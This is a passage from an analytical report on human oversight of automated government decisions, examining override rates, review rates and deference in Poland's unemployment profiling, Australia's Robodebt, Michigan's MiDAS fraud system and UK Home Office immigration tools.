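| II | In between | Placement, careers advice, training, work experience, subsidised jobs, help with starting a business | 63–68% |
| III | Furthest from a job | Optional or outsourced programmes, where the local job centre ran any | 29–35% |

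Few job centres ran the programmes meant for profile III, so roughly a third of unemployed people could get almost no help. They had no legal way to appeal against their profile.

The designers made some of the most important choices before any counsellor met a claimant. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the ministry's statistical reports and the scoring rules, which the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, had won in court. They found that the designers first decided what share of people should land in each profile, initially 20%, 60% and 20%, and then set the boundaries to produce those shares. The designers also adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers on a scale vary together, without checking whether the points matched people's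 chances of finding work. The penalty for speaking no foreign language was 7 points, while the penalty for being out of work for one to two years was 2.

Nobody tested whether the scores measured employability, so an auditor has no error rate to compare with the override rate and no correct profiles against which to judge the counsellors.

### Where the override figure comes from

AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, put overrides at "just under 1 in 100 cases" in its April 2019 article *Poland*, citing early statistics. The ministry's own figure was lower, at 0.58% of all profiling cases, or about one in 170. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* traces that figure to a letter the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found the same percentage in a 2014 ministry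 report, which they use to date the matching acceptance rate of 99.4% to the first six months of profiling.

The denominator is every profile the software proposed in that period. Each one went through a counsellor, so the nominal review rate was 100%.

About half of the staff who did profiling never changed a result. The 2021 article gives the share as 51.7%, while the earlier one reports that 49.3% had changed at least one. These figures add up to 101%, so they must differ slightly in date or definition, or one contains an error. Nobody made any corrections in 32% of job centres.

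Job centres were also unusually busy in the first six months, because they had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. Corrections probably became more common later, but stayed below 4%.

### Why counsellors left the profile alone

The simplest explanation is that counsellors had little time to reconsider a result. In 2014 there were an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Staff at one short-handed office estimated that they saw 60 to 70 people a day and that each interview took about 7 minutes, which fills a working day with no breaks. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, according to ministry data. In 2015, 69% of interviews took 4 minutes or less, leaving at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Some counsellors saved time by skipping questions they thought they could answer themselves.

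Overriding the tool also took more effort than accepting its result, as it does in some British immigration software. Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but had to type a justification if they changed it. A message reminded them that the system recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Profiling the unemployed* adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

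In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human cognition and neglected the conditions in which staff work. She groups those conditions into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Her study combines several methods, and the wider project behind it included a representative online survey in 2019. Researchers drew 190 job centres from four bands of local unemployment and randomly selected one employee who did profiling at each. They had already done qualitative research in four counties, and they also interviewed people who had designed the profiling tool or worked on the legislation.

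Much of the project's published evidence fits her four groups. On policy, the ministry gave counsellors the final say but also wanted uniform decisions. Its handbook allowed them to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers, which invites suspicion of the claimant more than of the tool. The caseloads and the open-plan offices where many interviews took place without privacy belong under organisation, and the green warning and the closed answer lists belong under technology.

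Professionalism is the most interesting of the four because it can lead staff to agree with the software as well as defer to it. Some staff believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get health insurance. One counsellor welcomed the short, infrequent meetings that went with the profile: "I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers." She may have been wrong about these people, but she was not suppressing her own judgment to follow the software. Job centres also received extra money for good employment results, which gave staff another reason to concentrate on the most promising people.

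These findings make automation bias seem an incomplete explanation for why Polish job centre staff followed the algorithm. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. People who follow a tool they distrust are more likely to be responding to their workload or their managers than to be placing too much trust in its results. It is harder to tell how much each influence contributed, because every job centre had the same software and national rules.

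### How much deference the low rate could hide

As with the two offices that had identical override rates, the 0.58% alone does not show how often counsellors deferred. The 2019 survey helps narrow this down because staff reported what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them.

| When the profile seemed wrong | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Usually corrected it | 40% |
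| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| Usually left it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

A third of respondents usually or always left a result unchanged when they believed it was wrong, which is better evidence of deference than anything in the override log.

If the answer "usually corrected" means three times in four and "usually left" means one time in four, staff acted on about 59% of their disagreements. They overrode fewer than 4% of profiles, so they would have disagreed with fewer than 7% and deferred on fewer than 3%. On this rough estimate, deference occurred but was uncommon, and overrides were rare mostly because staff agreed with the profiles.

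This may be too generous. Staff may overstate how often they went against the software's result, and the calculation gives a counsellor who profiled thirty people the same weight as one who profiled three thousand. More seriously, a profile can only "seem wrong" to someone who has formed a view of the case, so the survey misses deference by counsellors who rushed through the questions.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the ministry took the low rate of corrections, and the absence of mass opposition from staff, as a sign that the tool was classifying people properly. Yet the ministry acknowledged in its own reports that staff avoided making corrections. In November 2014 it tried to encourage more, partly by adding a list of ready-made justifications. It also cited past corrections as one reason for redrawing the boundaries between profiles. The evidence used to adjust the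 tool therefore left out any correction that a counsellor was too busy or too nervous to make.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. Suppose a homeless man says he can't find work because he has no address. Homelessness is not on the list, so the counsellor has to tick something else. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she would choose "too much competition" if the missing address seemed to be the main obstacle, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the man ended up in profile III whatever the score.

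Conditional answers also left room for the counsellor's judgment. A woman might agree to commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness to commute. The woman could not see which answer the counsellor ticked.

In the 2019 survey, 61% of respondents said that in at least half of their interviews they met circumstances that the answer list did not cover, and 82% reworded questions at least that often. Most rewording was probably ordinary help with a badly written questionnaire, which two thirds of counsellors thought unemployed people had trouble answering. It becomes an unrecorded override when the counsellor chooses answers to reach a particular profile. Niklas reports that some staff did adjust the profile to what the unemployed person expected, so counsellors changed outcomes more often than the logged rate shows. Nobody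 has published a count of these cases, so the size of the difference is unknown.

That counsellors changed answers to steer the profile weakens the claim that the tool had displaced their judgment, but it offers little reassurance to the people they profiled. A counsellor who changes a profile openly leaves a reason that someone can check, whereas one who changes an answer leaves a false or doubtful statement about the person in the file, with a profile that appears to follow from it. Counsellors' ability to steer the result also depended on how well they understood the scoring. To detect the practice, an auditor would have to compare recorded interviews with the ticked answers, or look for answers that counsellors changed after seeing a result, because comparing the proposed profile with the final one would not reveal it.

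Practice also differed by area. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while elsewhere staff used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The 32% of job centres that recorded no corrections fit this account, because chance alone is a poor explanation for them. An office that profiled 1,000 people and corrected results at the national override rate of 0.58% would have had about a 0.3% chance of recording none, and the average office had several thousand people registered. The national rate therefore averages over offices that used the same software in quite different ways.

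### The audit, the court ruling and the end of profiling

In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the 44% as a share of staff instead of offices. Neither percentage measures how often staff thought a particular profile was wrong, because a counsellor could find profiling pointless and still see no reason to move a given person from profile II.

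Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the system as part of a wider audit of job centres and found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring treated women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. In its 2019 report, the audit office concluded that the lack of support for people in that profile had helped to prolong their unemployment. If so, a counsellor who accepted a doubtful assignment to profile III could do the person lasting harm.

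The Ombudsman brought two complaints to the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), which the Tribunal's judgment sets out (*Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The first was that unemployed people had no adequate way to challenge their profile. The second was that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, determined which personal data job centres could use. The Tribunal struck down the provision behind the second complaint. This ground was narrow, since parliament could have met it by moving the list of data into a statute, and it did not depend on whether counsellors exercised any real judgment. In a separate notice, the Tribunal alerted parliament and the minister to gaps in the procedure for assigning profiles.

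Whether a person exercised real judgment mattered legally. The legal article *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* explains that until May 2018, Polish data protection law generally prohibited final decisions in individual cases based solely on automated processing. In its reasons for the bill to abolish profiling, published by the Sejm (the lower house of parliament), the government still maintained that the counsellor who conducts the interview makes the final decision on the profile.

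The government withdrew profiling in 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the Tribunal's judgment and the evaluation in job centres.

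## Debt and fraud notices without human checks in Australia and Michigan

In Poland, a counsellor handled every profile. But in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, software compared records and, when it found a mismatch, issued notices claiming that people owed money, often before any official had opened the file.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid social security benefits through its Centrelink programme. The amount depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, which they had to report as they went along. The tax office recorded only the total each employer had paid them over a period of up to a full tax year. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of records. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023)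 reprints its account of how the process worked.

The system selected people who had reported less income than their employers had. DHS wrote to them and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights covered by the employer's report. It treated them as overpaid in any fortnight where this average exceeded what they could earn without losing benefit. It then added up the supposed overpayments and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. DHS took the money from their current benefits or asked for repayments. If they didn't respond, it could use debt collectors or seize their tax refunds.

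A simplified example shows how averaging produces a false debt. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the full year.

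| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | $1,000 | $500 |
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

With the penalty, she owes $2,860 even though she reported everything correctly. Averaging can also understate the debt of people who did conceal income. If she had claimed benefit all year and hidden the job, her true debt would be $5,850, but averaging would put it at only $5,200 before the penalty.

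*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the complaint of Ms C, who studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She agreed online that the yearly totals were right and received a debt of $4,386.09. Payslips were hard to get because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. Staff later reassessed the debt by hand and reduced it to $507.55.

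Officials had warned about averaging before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that in November 2014 an adviser at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set benefits policy, wrote that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that it was unclear how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt that way. In the same month DHS tried the method on old cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of them, while about 20% of its manual investigations ended with no debt. The two sets of cases may differ, but officials should have been concerned that the method found a debt in nearly every mismatch.

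### What was left for compliance officers

Before Robodebt, DHS had matched tax and benefit records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason for a compliance officer to investigate. The officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Under Robodebt, DHS stopped using its powers to get evidence from employers and left people to find it themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. To push people online, DHS left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters.

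The volume changed just as much. Glenn reports that officers had investigated about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. DHS expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, 39 times as many as officers had investigated. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, matching the officers' previous yearly total. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

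Robodebt let mismatches produce debts without an investigation, whereas under the old process a mismatch that nobody investigated produced no debt. DHS had a plausible case for the change. It had staff to review only about 30,000 people a year by the old method, and it originally planned to keep that method for the highest-risk cases. No officer would have looked at most of the others, so the software arguably took no judgment away from anyone.

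The review rate also depends on whether mismatches or debts count as the output. Debts are the more useful denominator. Before Robodebt, officers examined the cases behind all the debts that the old process raised, whereas DHS designed the online system so that they would see few such cases. If every mismatch counts instead, DHS reviewed only about 7% of them even under the old system. That figure makes the old system look careless, although the other 93% cost nobody any money.

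Having an officer in the process did not solve the problem. For a year from July 2015, while DHS was building the online system, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches. After public criticism in early 2017, DHS again assigned an officer when someone did not answer its letters.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records what officers did in Deanna Amato's case. DHS sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014. At 8.21 one morning in February 2018, an officer ran the averaging calculation, which produced a provisional debt. Within minutes the officer phoned her and left a message. The next day, after a second unanswered call, an officer applied the averaged figures at 11.42. Her employer had reported $24,811 for the full tax year, and the calculation spread it over all twelve months, although her benefit had started only in late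 March.

DHS's instructions required officers to search the person's record for anything that might explain the mismatch. But officers could not use the fortnightly earnings the person had reported unless that person verified them in a conversation. An officer who suspected that the average was wrong therefore had little basis for a different result. The officer had lost much of her discretion, and this loss would not appear in a log that recorded her check as a review. The decision time in the log would also be more than 27 hours, most of it spent waiting for Amato to call back.

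### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether those who had received them had committed fraud. Michigan introduced it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024). It operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases going back as far as 2007, Government Technology reports. Gray, a professor who raised concerns with the US Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS might send a claimant five or six notices of ineligibility and then a fraud notice for each.

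The state later reviewed the fraud findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings that software made alone and findings that the software referred to an investigator. The figures exclude 4,955 cases already settled through appeals.

| How the fraud finding was made | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
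|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

News reports often give a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review. In that review, the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it checked, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. If the 40,195 cases include all 22,427, about 74% of the rest were reversed. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the automated findings that people had not appealed.

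In most reversed cases, the agency still concluded that the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to, but that she had not intended to defraud anyone. Fraud depends on intent, and a mismatch between two wage records is poor evidence of it. Deciding whether a claimant lied or misunderstood a form calls for deliberation, but the agency used MiDAS to make that decision about 40,000 times without any deliberation.

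Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so the difference between the 85% and 44% error rates doesn't show how much investigators reduced errors. If MiDAS referred the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, investigators could have approved every one and still had a lower reversal rate. But if it referred the most doubtful cases, the difference would understate how much they helped.

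The figures also leave out accusations that investigators dropped, because the state reviewed only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The published rates therefore don't show how many wrong accusations investigators caught. Investigators may have cleared nobody, in which case 44% of the accusations referred to them were wrong from the start. But suppose 85% of the referred accusations were originally wrong, as with the automated ones, and investigators never dropped a sound one. They would then have had to clear about 62,000 people, catching 86% of the wrong accusations, to end up with 22,589 findings of which 44% were wrong.

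The 44% reversal rate is still damning. Investigators handled nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the state later withdrew. The state conducted its review under new leadership and political pressure, so it may have reversed some findings too readily, but it would have had to do so very often to produce a rate that high.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had originally had some involvement, and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. Like Robodebt, it had assumed that people earned the same amount every week, including weeks when they had no work. Staff involvement did not stop the agency from relying on those averages.

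An investigator who made a wrong finding may still have weighed everything in a file that lacked the claimant's weekly wages. Dutch officials similarly reviewed childcare benefit files without being told why software had selected them. But a fraud finding depends on the weekly wages and the claimant's intent, and the investigator could not weigh these if nobody had obtained the wages or asked what the claimant intended. The human step in Michigan did not ensure that anyone considered those facts, though it may have prevented some false accusations.

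### Why the review rate is the clearest indicator here

The review rate is zero for the 40,195 automated findings and 36% across all 62,784 findings. The zero rate can be interpreted without a blind review or staff survey, because officials cannot have deliberated about cases they never saw.

This figure depends on what counts as a review. In May 2017 the state said roughly 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. It did not explain the difference, though the earlier number may have included clerical work. With 28,000 as the numerator, the review rate would be 45%.

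The override rate is undefined for the automated findings because officials reviewed none of them, so the calculation is zero divided by zero. An agency that divided by all outputs instead could report that staff had overridden 0% of 40,195 findings, which would suggest that they had agreed with every one. Decision time is also undefined because no official opened a case. Neither the software's processing time nor the average time for cases that did reach staff is a substitute. That average would look normal even if the agency sent 1% of its findings to careful investigators and the rest straight to claimants.

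The explainability gap can be measured even when no person reviews the decisions, and it was probably wide in both places. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, although the rule could be stated in one sentence. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency needed to better inform people why it had accused them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

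A review rate of zero is much more informative than a high one, because Amato's case would count as reviewed, as would all the Michigan findings that investigators wrongly upheld.

### Appeals as a late warning

When no official checks a decision before it takes effect, a judge may be the first person to examine it. Appeals can therefore show that review is missing, but only after people have received the demands and, in many cases, started paying.

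Appeals also depend on people knowing that they can appeal. Appeals settled only about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. The state auditor found that inadequate notice had prevented timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), so the low figure doesn't show that most of the accused accepted the findings. When people did appeal, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases. That result could have exaggerated the problem, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the state later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the problem did extend beyond the appealed cases.

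In Australia, DHS ignored warnings about Robodebt that came early enough to matter. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some Robodebts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS obtained other evidence in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

The Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about government, also missed the problem. In April 2017 Glenn, then Acting Ombudsman, concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". He was right that the 20% of cases ending without a debt were not an error rate, since DHS had only asked those people for an explanation. But the other 80% were not evidence of accuracy, because the system could raise a debt even when a letter went to an old address.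 The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that a DHS official had misled colleagues preparing the original Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first applicant's debt as zero, avoiding a ruling on averaging. The government settled the second applicant Amato's case in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The court rejected the evidence as well as the lack of review. Even an official who deliberated carefully could not lawfully have found a debt on that evidence alone.

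### Settlements and reforms

The Australian government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for $112 million, but the Royal Commission later found evidence the settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments from certain tax and benefit rules. Michigan agreed to a $20 million class settlement after nearly nine years. The state had also said in its 2017 review that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

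Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the late warnings. The Commission recommended that agencies that automate decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and publish the underlying rules for experts to examine. It also wanted a body with power to audit automated systems, a way to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and publication of significant first-tier rulings. The government accepted the report's recommendations, some only in principle.

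Legislation has been slower. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). That ban might not have covered Robodebt, because officials could have presented the scheme as arithmetic. The bill's separate ban on unlawful automation fits Robodebt better. In October, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the employment department was preparing to resume some automated penalties for people on welfare. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy.

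Michigan stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires staff to review every accusation. Between January 2020 and December 2022, its unemployment agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The 99.9% figure does not show how many accusations staff rejected or how long they spent on each. The agency needs an override rate and a decision time to measure these, and it can calculate both now that people review the cases again.

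## Immigration enforcement tools at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, which runs immigration control in the UK, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement action. Another tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), helped staff review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. A Home Office official has to accept or reject each tool's recommendations before they take effect, whereas Michigan's software could accuse someone of fraud without any official's involvement. The review rate is therefore a poor measure of deliberation here, and what officials have to do in each review matters much more.

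### How a case reaches a caseworker

IPIC applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes people under set conditions and proposes a next action, according to the Home Office's submissions in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024). It is not a machine-learning model. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), which the department disclosed with heavy redactions, shows that managers can then filter the recommendations by people's age, nationality, location and the dates they must report to the authorities. Managers assign the filtered recommendations to a group of caseworkers and choose the order. A caseworker who clicks "Get Next" receives the highest-priority recommendation waiting in her groups.

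Under the manual, the official must check Atlas, a Home Office case-management system, and any other departmental systems before she decides. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or briefly put it on hold.

The Home Office has redacted the actions that IPIC can recommend. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, says that the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other departments. The Home Office replies that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, only which case a caseworker should take up next. This understates IPIC's role, because by the department's own definition accepting a recommendation means that "the immigration action is appropriate". The caseworker is therefore responding to a proposed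 action as well as to the order of cases.

Managers can also keep cases away from caseworkers. The manual suggests filtering out unwanted recommendations or assigning them to a group with no caseworkers. If IPIC recommends 1,000 people and a manager assigns 400 of them to such a group, the review rate is at most 60%. The Home Office could still truthfully say, as it told the regulator, that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant.

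As with the DWP advances model, the official who reviews a case has no say in whether it is selected for review. Privacy International argues that filtering by nationality may be direct discrimination. If it is, reviewing each selected person's case carefully would not fix it, because the unfairness would be in who was selected.

### The effort of accepting and rejecting

To accept a recommendation, a caseworker clicks "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that she has recorded any updates in the case-management system. To reject one, she clicks "Reject", ticks at least one reason from a list, explains the reason and clicks "Confirm".

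Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. This is broadly right, but the manual tells caseworkers to explain their reasons for a rejection without stating whether the software lets them leave the explanation blank. If it does, a caseworker can reject a recommendation with only a ticked box and two clicks.

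Even a small difference in the time needed to accept or reject a recommendation can add up. If a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day, doubts 12 of them, and needs two minutes longer to reject one than to accept it, acting on all her doubts would add 24 minutes to her day. She can't avoid the writing by putting a case on hold, because that also requires a reason and an explanation.

But the clicks are only part of the work, because an accepted action doesn't happen until staff enter it in the main casework system. Accepting may therefore create more work than rejecting. Rejecting can also involve further data entry, since caseworkers are supposed to update other systems where necessary so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. The caseworker reviewing a recommendation still has a reason to accept it if colleagues carry out the action, but she may have a reason to reject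 it if she has to carry out the action herself.

Privacy International also objects that caseworkers have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance, because rejected recommendations stay on their tab for 20 days and accepted ones for 5. This is weaker evidence of a push towards acceptance. A caseworker who regrets an acceptance after a week can presumably still stop the action in the main casework system, and the shorter deadline is unlikely to lead many caseworkers to accept a recommendation they doubt.

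The Home Office has a good reason to ask caseworkers why they reject recommendations, because the explanations, according to the manual, help identify faults in the rules or the data. If caseworkers keep rejecting one rule's recommendations because the people have already left the country, someone can fix the rule. But this reveals only faults that a caseworker noticed and acted on. The Home Office could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances, which would make the effort of accepting and rejecting slightly more equal and show what caseworkers had checked.

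Even a diligent caseworker would find some errors hard to notice. Privacy International says thousands of people have been listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If the error is in Atlas, checking IPIC against Atlas may only confirm it.

Like Home Office caseworkers, Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it, and researchers later asked them what they did when a profile seemed wrong. The Home Office manual is evidence that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort on screen than accepting one. Without a similar survey of caseworkers, it is unclear how often they accept recommendations they doubt.

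### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", that it is not trained on data and that it does no profiling. IPIC only makes recommendations, and the final decision "always rests with the caseworker". The department encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It checks the data and business rules once a year by examining random samples.

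The Information Commissioner's Office accepted this account after reading the withheld material. But in this freedom of information dispute, it had to decide only whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, and it did not rule on whether the department's use of IPIC complies with data protection law. The requester still disputed the point about profiling, and wrote that the Home Office itself considered IPIC to be profiling with a significant effect on people.

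The absence of acceptance targets counts in the department's favour, because such targets would give staff a direct reason to suppress their doubts. Privacy International writes of "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures. Both sides could be right if managers set targets for the number of cases handled but not for the share accepted. Staff short of time would then still have a reason to choose the quicker response.

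The annual checks are less reassuring, because the Home Office describes them as checks on data and rules. Such checks could reveal that a rule selects the wrong people, but measuring caseworkers' deference to the tool would require a blind audit of the recommendations they accept, which the department's description doesn't mention. The legible part of the manual also does little to encourage caseworkers to reject recommendations, since it tells them to check the records and shows them which buttons to press.

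The Home Office argued for secrecy on the grounds that people who knew how it ranked cases could take steps to make their own a low priority. The requester replied that to manipulate IPIC, a person would need to know not only what it recommends but also how much weight it gives each factor, and be able to control those factors. The regulator sided with the Home Office.

IPIC therefore shows a weakness in the explainability gap as an indicator. The gap includes only decisions that an agency cannot explain, so it misses those that the agency can explain but won't. A rule-based tool should be easy to explain because the agency can look up which rule a person's record matched, and an auditor with full access might find almost no gap. Yet according to Privacy International, the people concerned received no information about how IPIC was used in their cases.

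### Which figures the Home Office could publish

Every user of the returns version of IPIC can open a "Reports" tab that shows how many recommendations caseworkers have accepted, rejected or put on hold over the last seven days, four weeks or six months. A downloadable spreadsheet adds the person's reference number, which caseworker decided, when, and which rejection reasons the caseworker ticked.

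The Home Office could therefore calculate an override rate for each rule, group or caseworker, leaving out cases on hold. The spreadsheet also flags whether a later decision has replaced an earlier one. If a caseworker changed an acceptance to a rejection, that would be some evidence that somebody had thought again, and a simple total would not show it.

Decision time is harder to calculate. The Home Office manual lists the times when a manager allocated a recommendation and when a caseworker acted on it, but not when the caseworker opened it. A caseworker may have spent one minute on a recommendation allocated on Monday and accepted on Thursday. If the spreadsheet records the hour and minute of each decision, the gap between a caseworker's consecutive decisions would be a rough substitute. Ten acceptances in five minutes would suggest that the caseworker had not followed the instruction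 to check Atlas every time.

None of these results appears in the disclosed manual, the regulator's decision or Privacy International's accounts of its complaint. The manual's sample report contains dummy data. The Home Office's argument for secrecy is much weaker for totals than for rules, because knowing that caseworkers rejected 4% or 40% of recommendations last month would not help anyone make their own case a low priority.

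### How EMRT narrowed the options

According to *‘Constantly on edge’* (2023), a report on GPS tagging, Home Office guidance requires staff to review electronic monitoring every three months and at other times, such as when a tagged person asks them to reconsider. EMRT produced recommendations for the quarterly reviews. Staff used it for more than 1,700 of these reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Home Office figures in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. That count does not show how often reviewers agreed with the recommendations.

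The tool generated a "harm score", which set the minimum time a person would spend on an ankle tag. It also recommended whether to keep the person on the tag or move them to a non-fitted device. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) describes these devices as using periodic biometric verification instead of a fitted GPS tag. Computer Weekly reports that people using them have to submit biometric information several times a day.

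EMRT could not recommend ending monitoring. A reviewer might read a man's file and conclude that he has kept to his bail conditions for a year and needs no monitoring. If the tool recommended keeping his tag, she could override it and move him to a non-fitted device, the mildest option it offers. The log would show an override and the man would be better off, but he would still be monitored, contrary to her conclusion from weighing his case. Restricted options can therefore displace an official's judgment even when she overrides the tool.

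That conclusion depends on whether she had another way to end the monitoring, because an official keeps any legal power to order an outcome that a tool can't recommend. Privacy International says that EMRT confined reviewers to accepting or rejecting its recommendation "without broader discretion". If reviewers could end monitoring by another route, the tool only made that outcome less visible. This is closer to the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, since a busy reviewer may never think of an option that isn't on the screen.

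The harm score may have displaced judgment more completely. If software calculated the score and the score fixed the minimum period, no official decided how long a person should wait before moving off the tag, and a reviewer could deliberate carefully every quarter without influencing that part of the decision. Privacy International also points to an unpublished policy that seems to treat any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. EMRT then used those breaches to assess whether the person had complied. A tag might lose contact because someone removed it or because of a technical fault, but a reviewer who saw only "breach" would not know there was anything to weigh.

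EMRT may also have had a benefit that the criticism overlooks. *‘Constantly on edge’* raised concerns that the Home Office was not carrying out the required reviews adequately. Faster reviews could mean that more people get one on time, and moving from an ankle tag to a non-fitted device is an improvement for many of them. But EMRT could have sped up reviews just as well if it had offered a third option.

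### Reasons that begin "I have decided"

EMRT also supplied ready-made decision text, beginning "I have decided", before the official had made a decision. This text would look the same in the file however long she had spent on the case.

Templates help officials cover the points the law requires and treat similar people alike. An official who has weighed a case can honestly sign standard wording, but that wording is not evidence that she weighed it.

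An auditor would learn more from details that a template could not contain. If the man had sent a doctor's letter about how the tag affected him, the decision should say what the official made of it. Generative AI makes this test less reliable, because software that can summarise a file, as the Home Office's does with asylum interviews, can also fill a letter with details that no official has considered. A reviewer's main reason, written down before they see any suggested text, would be better evidence.

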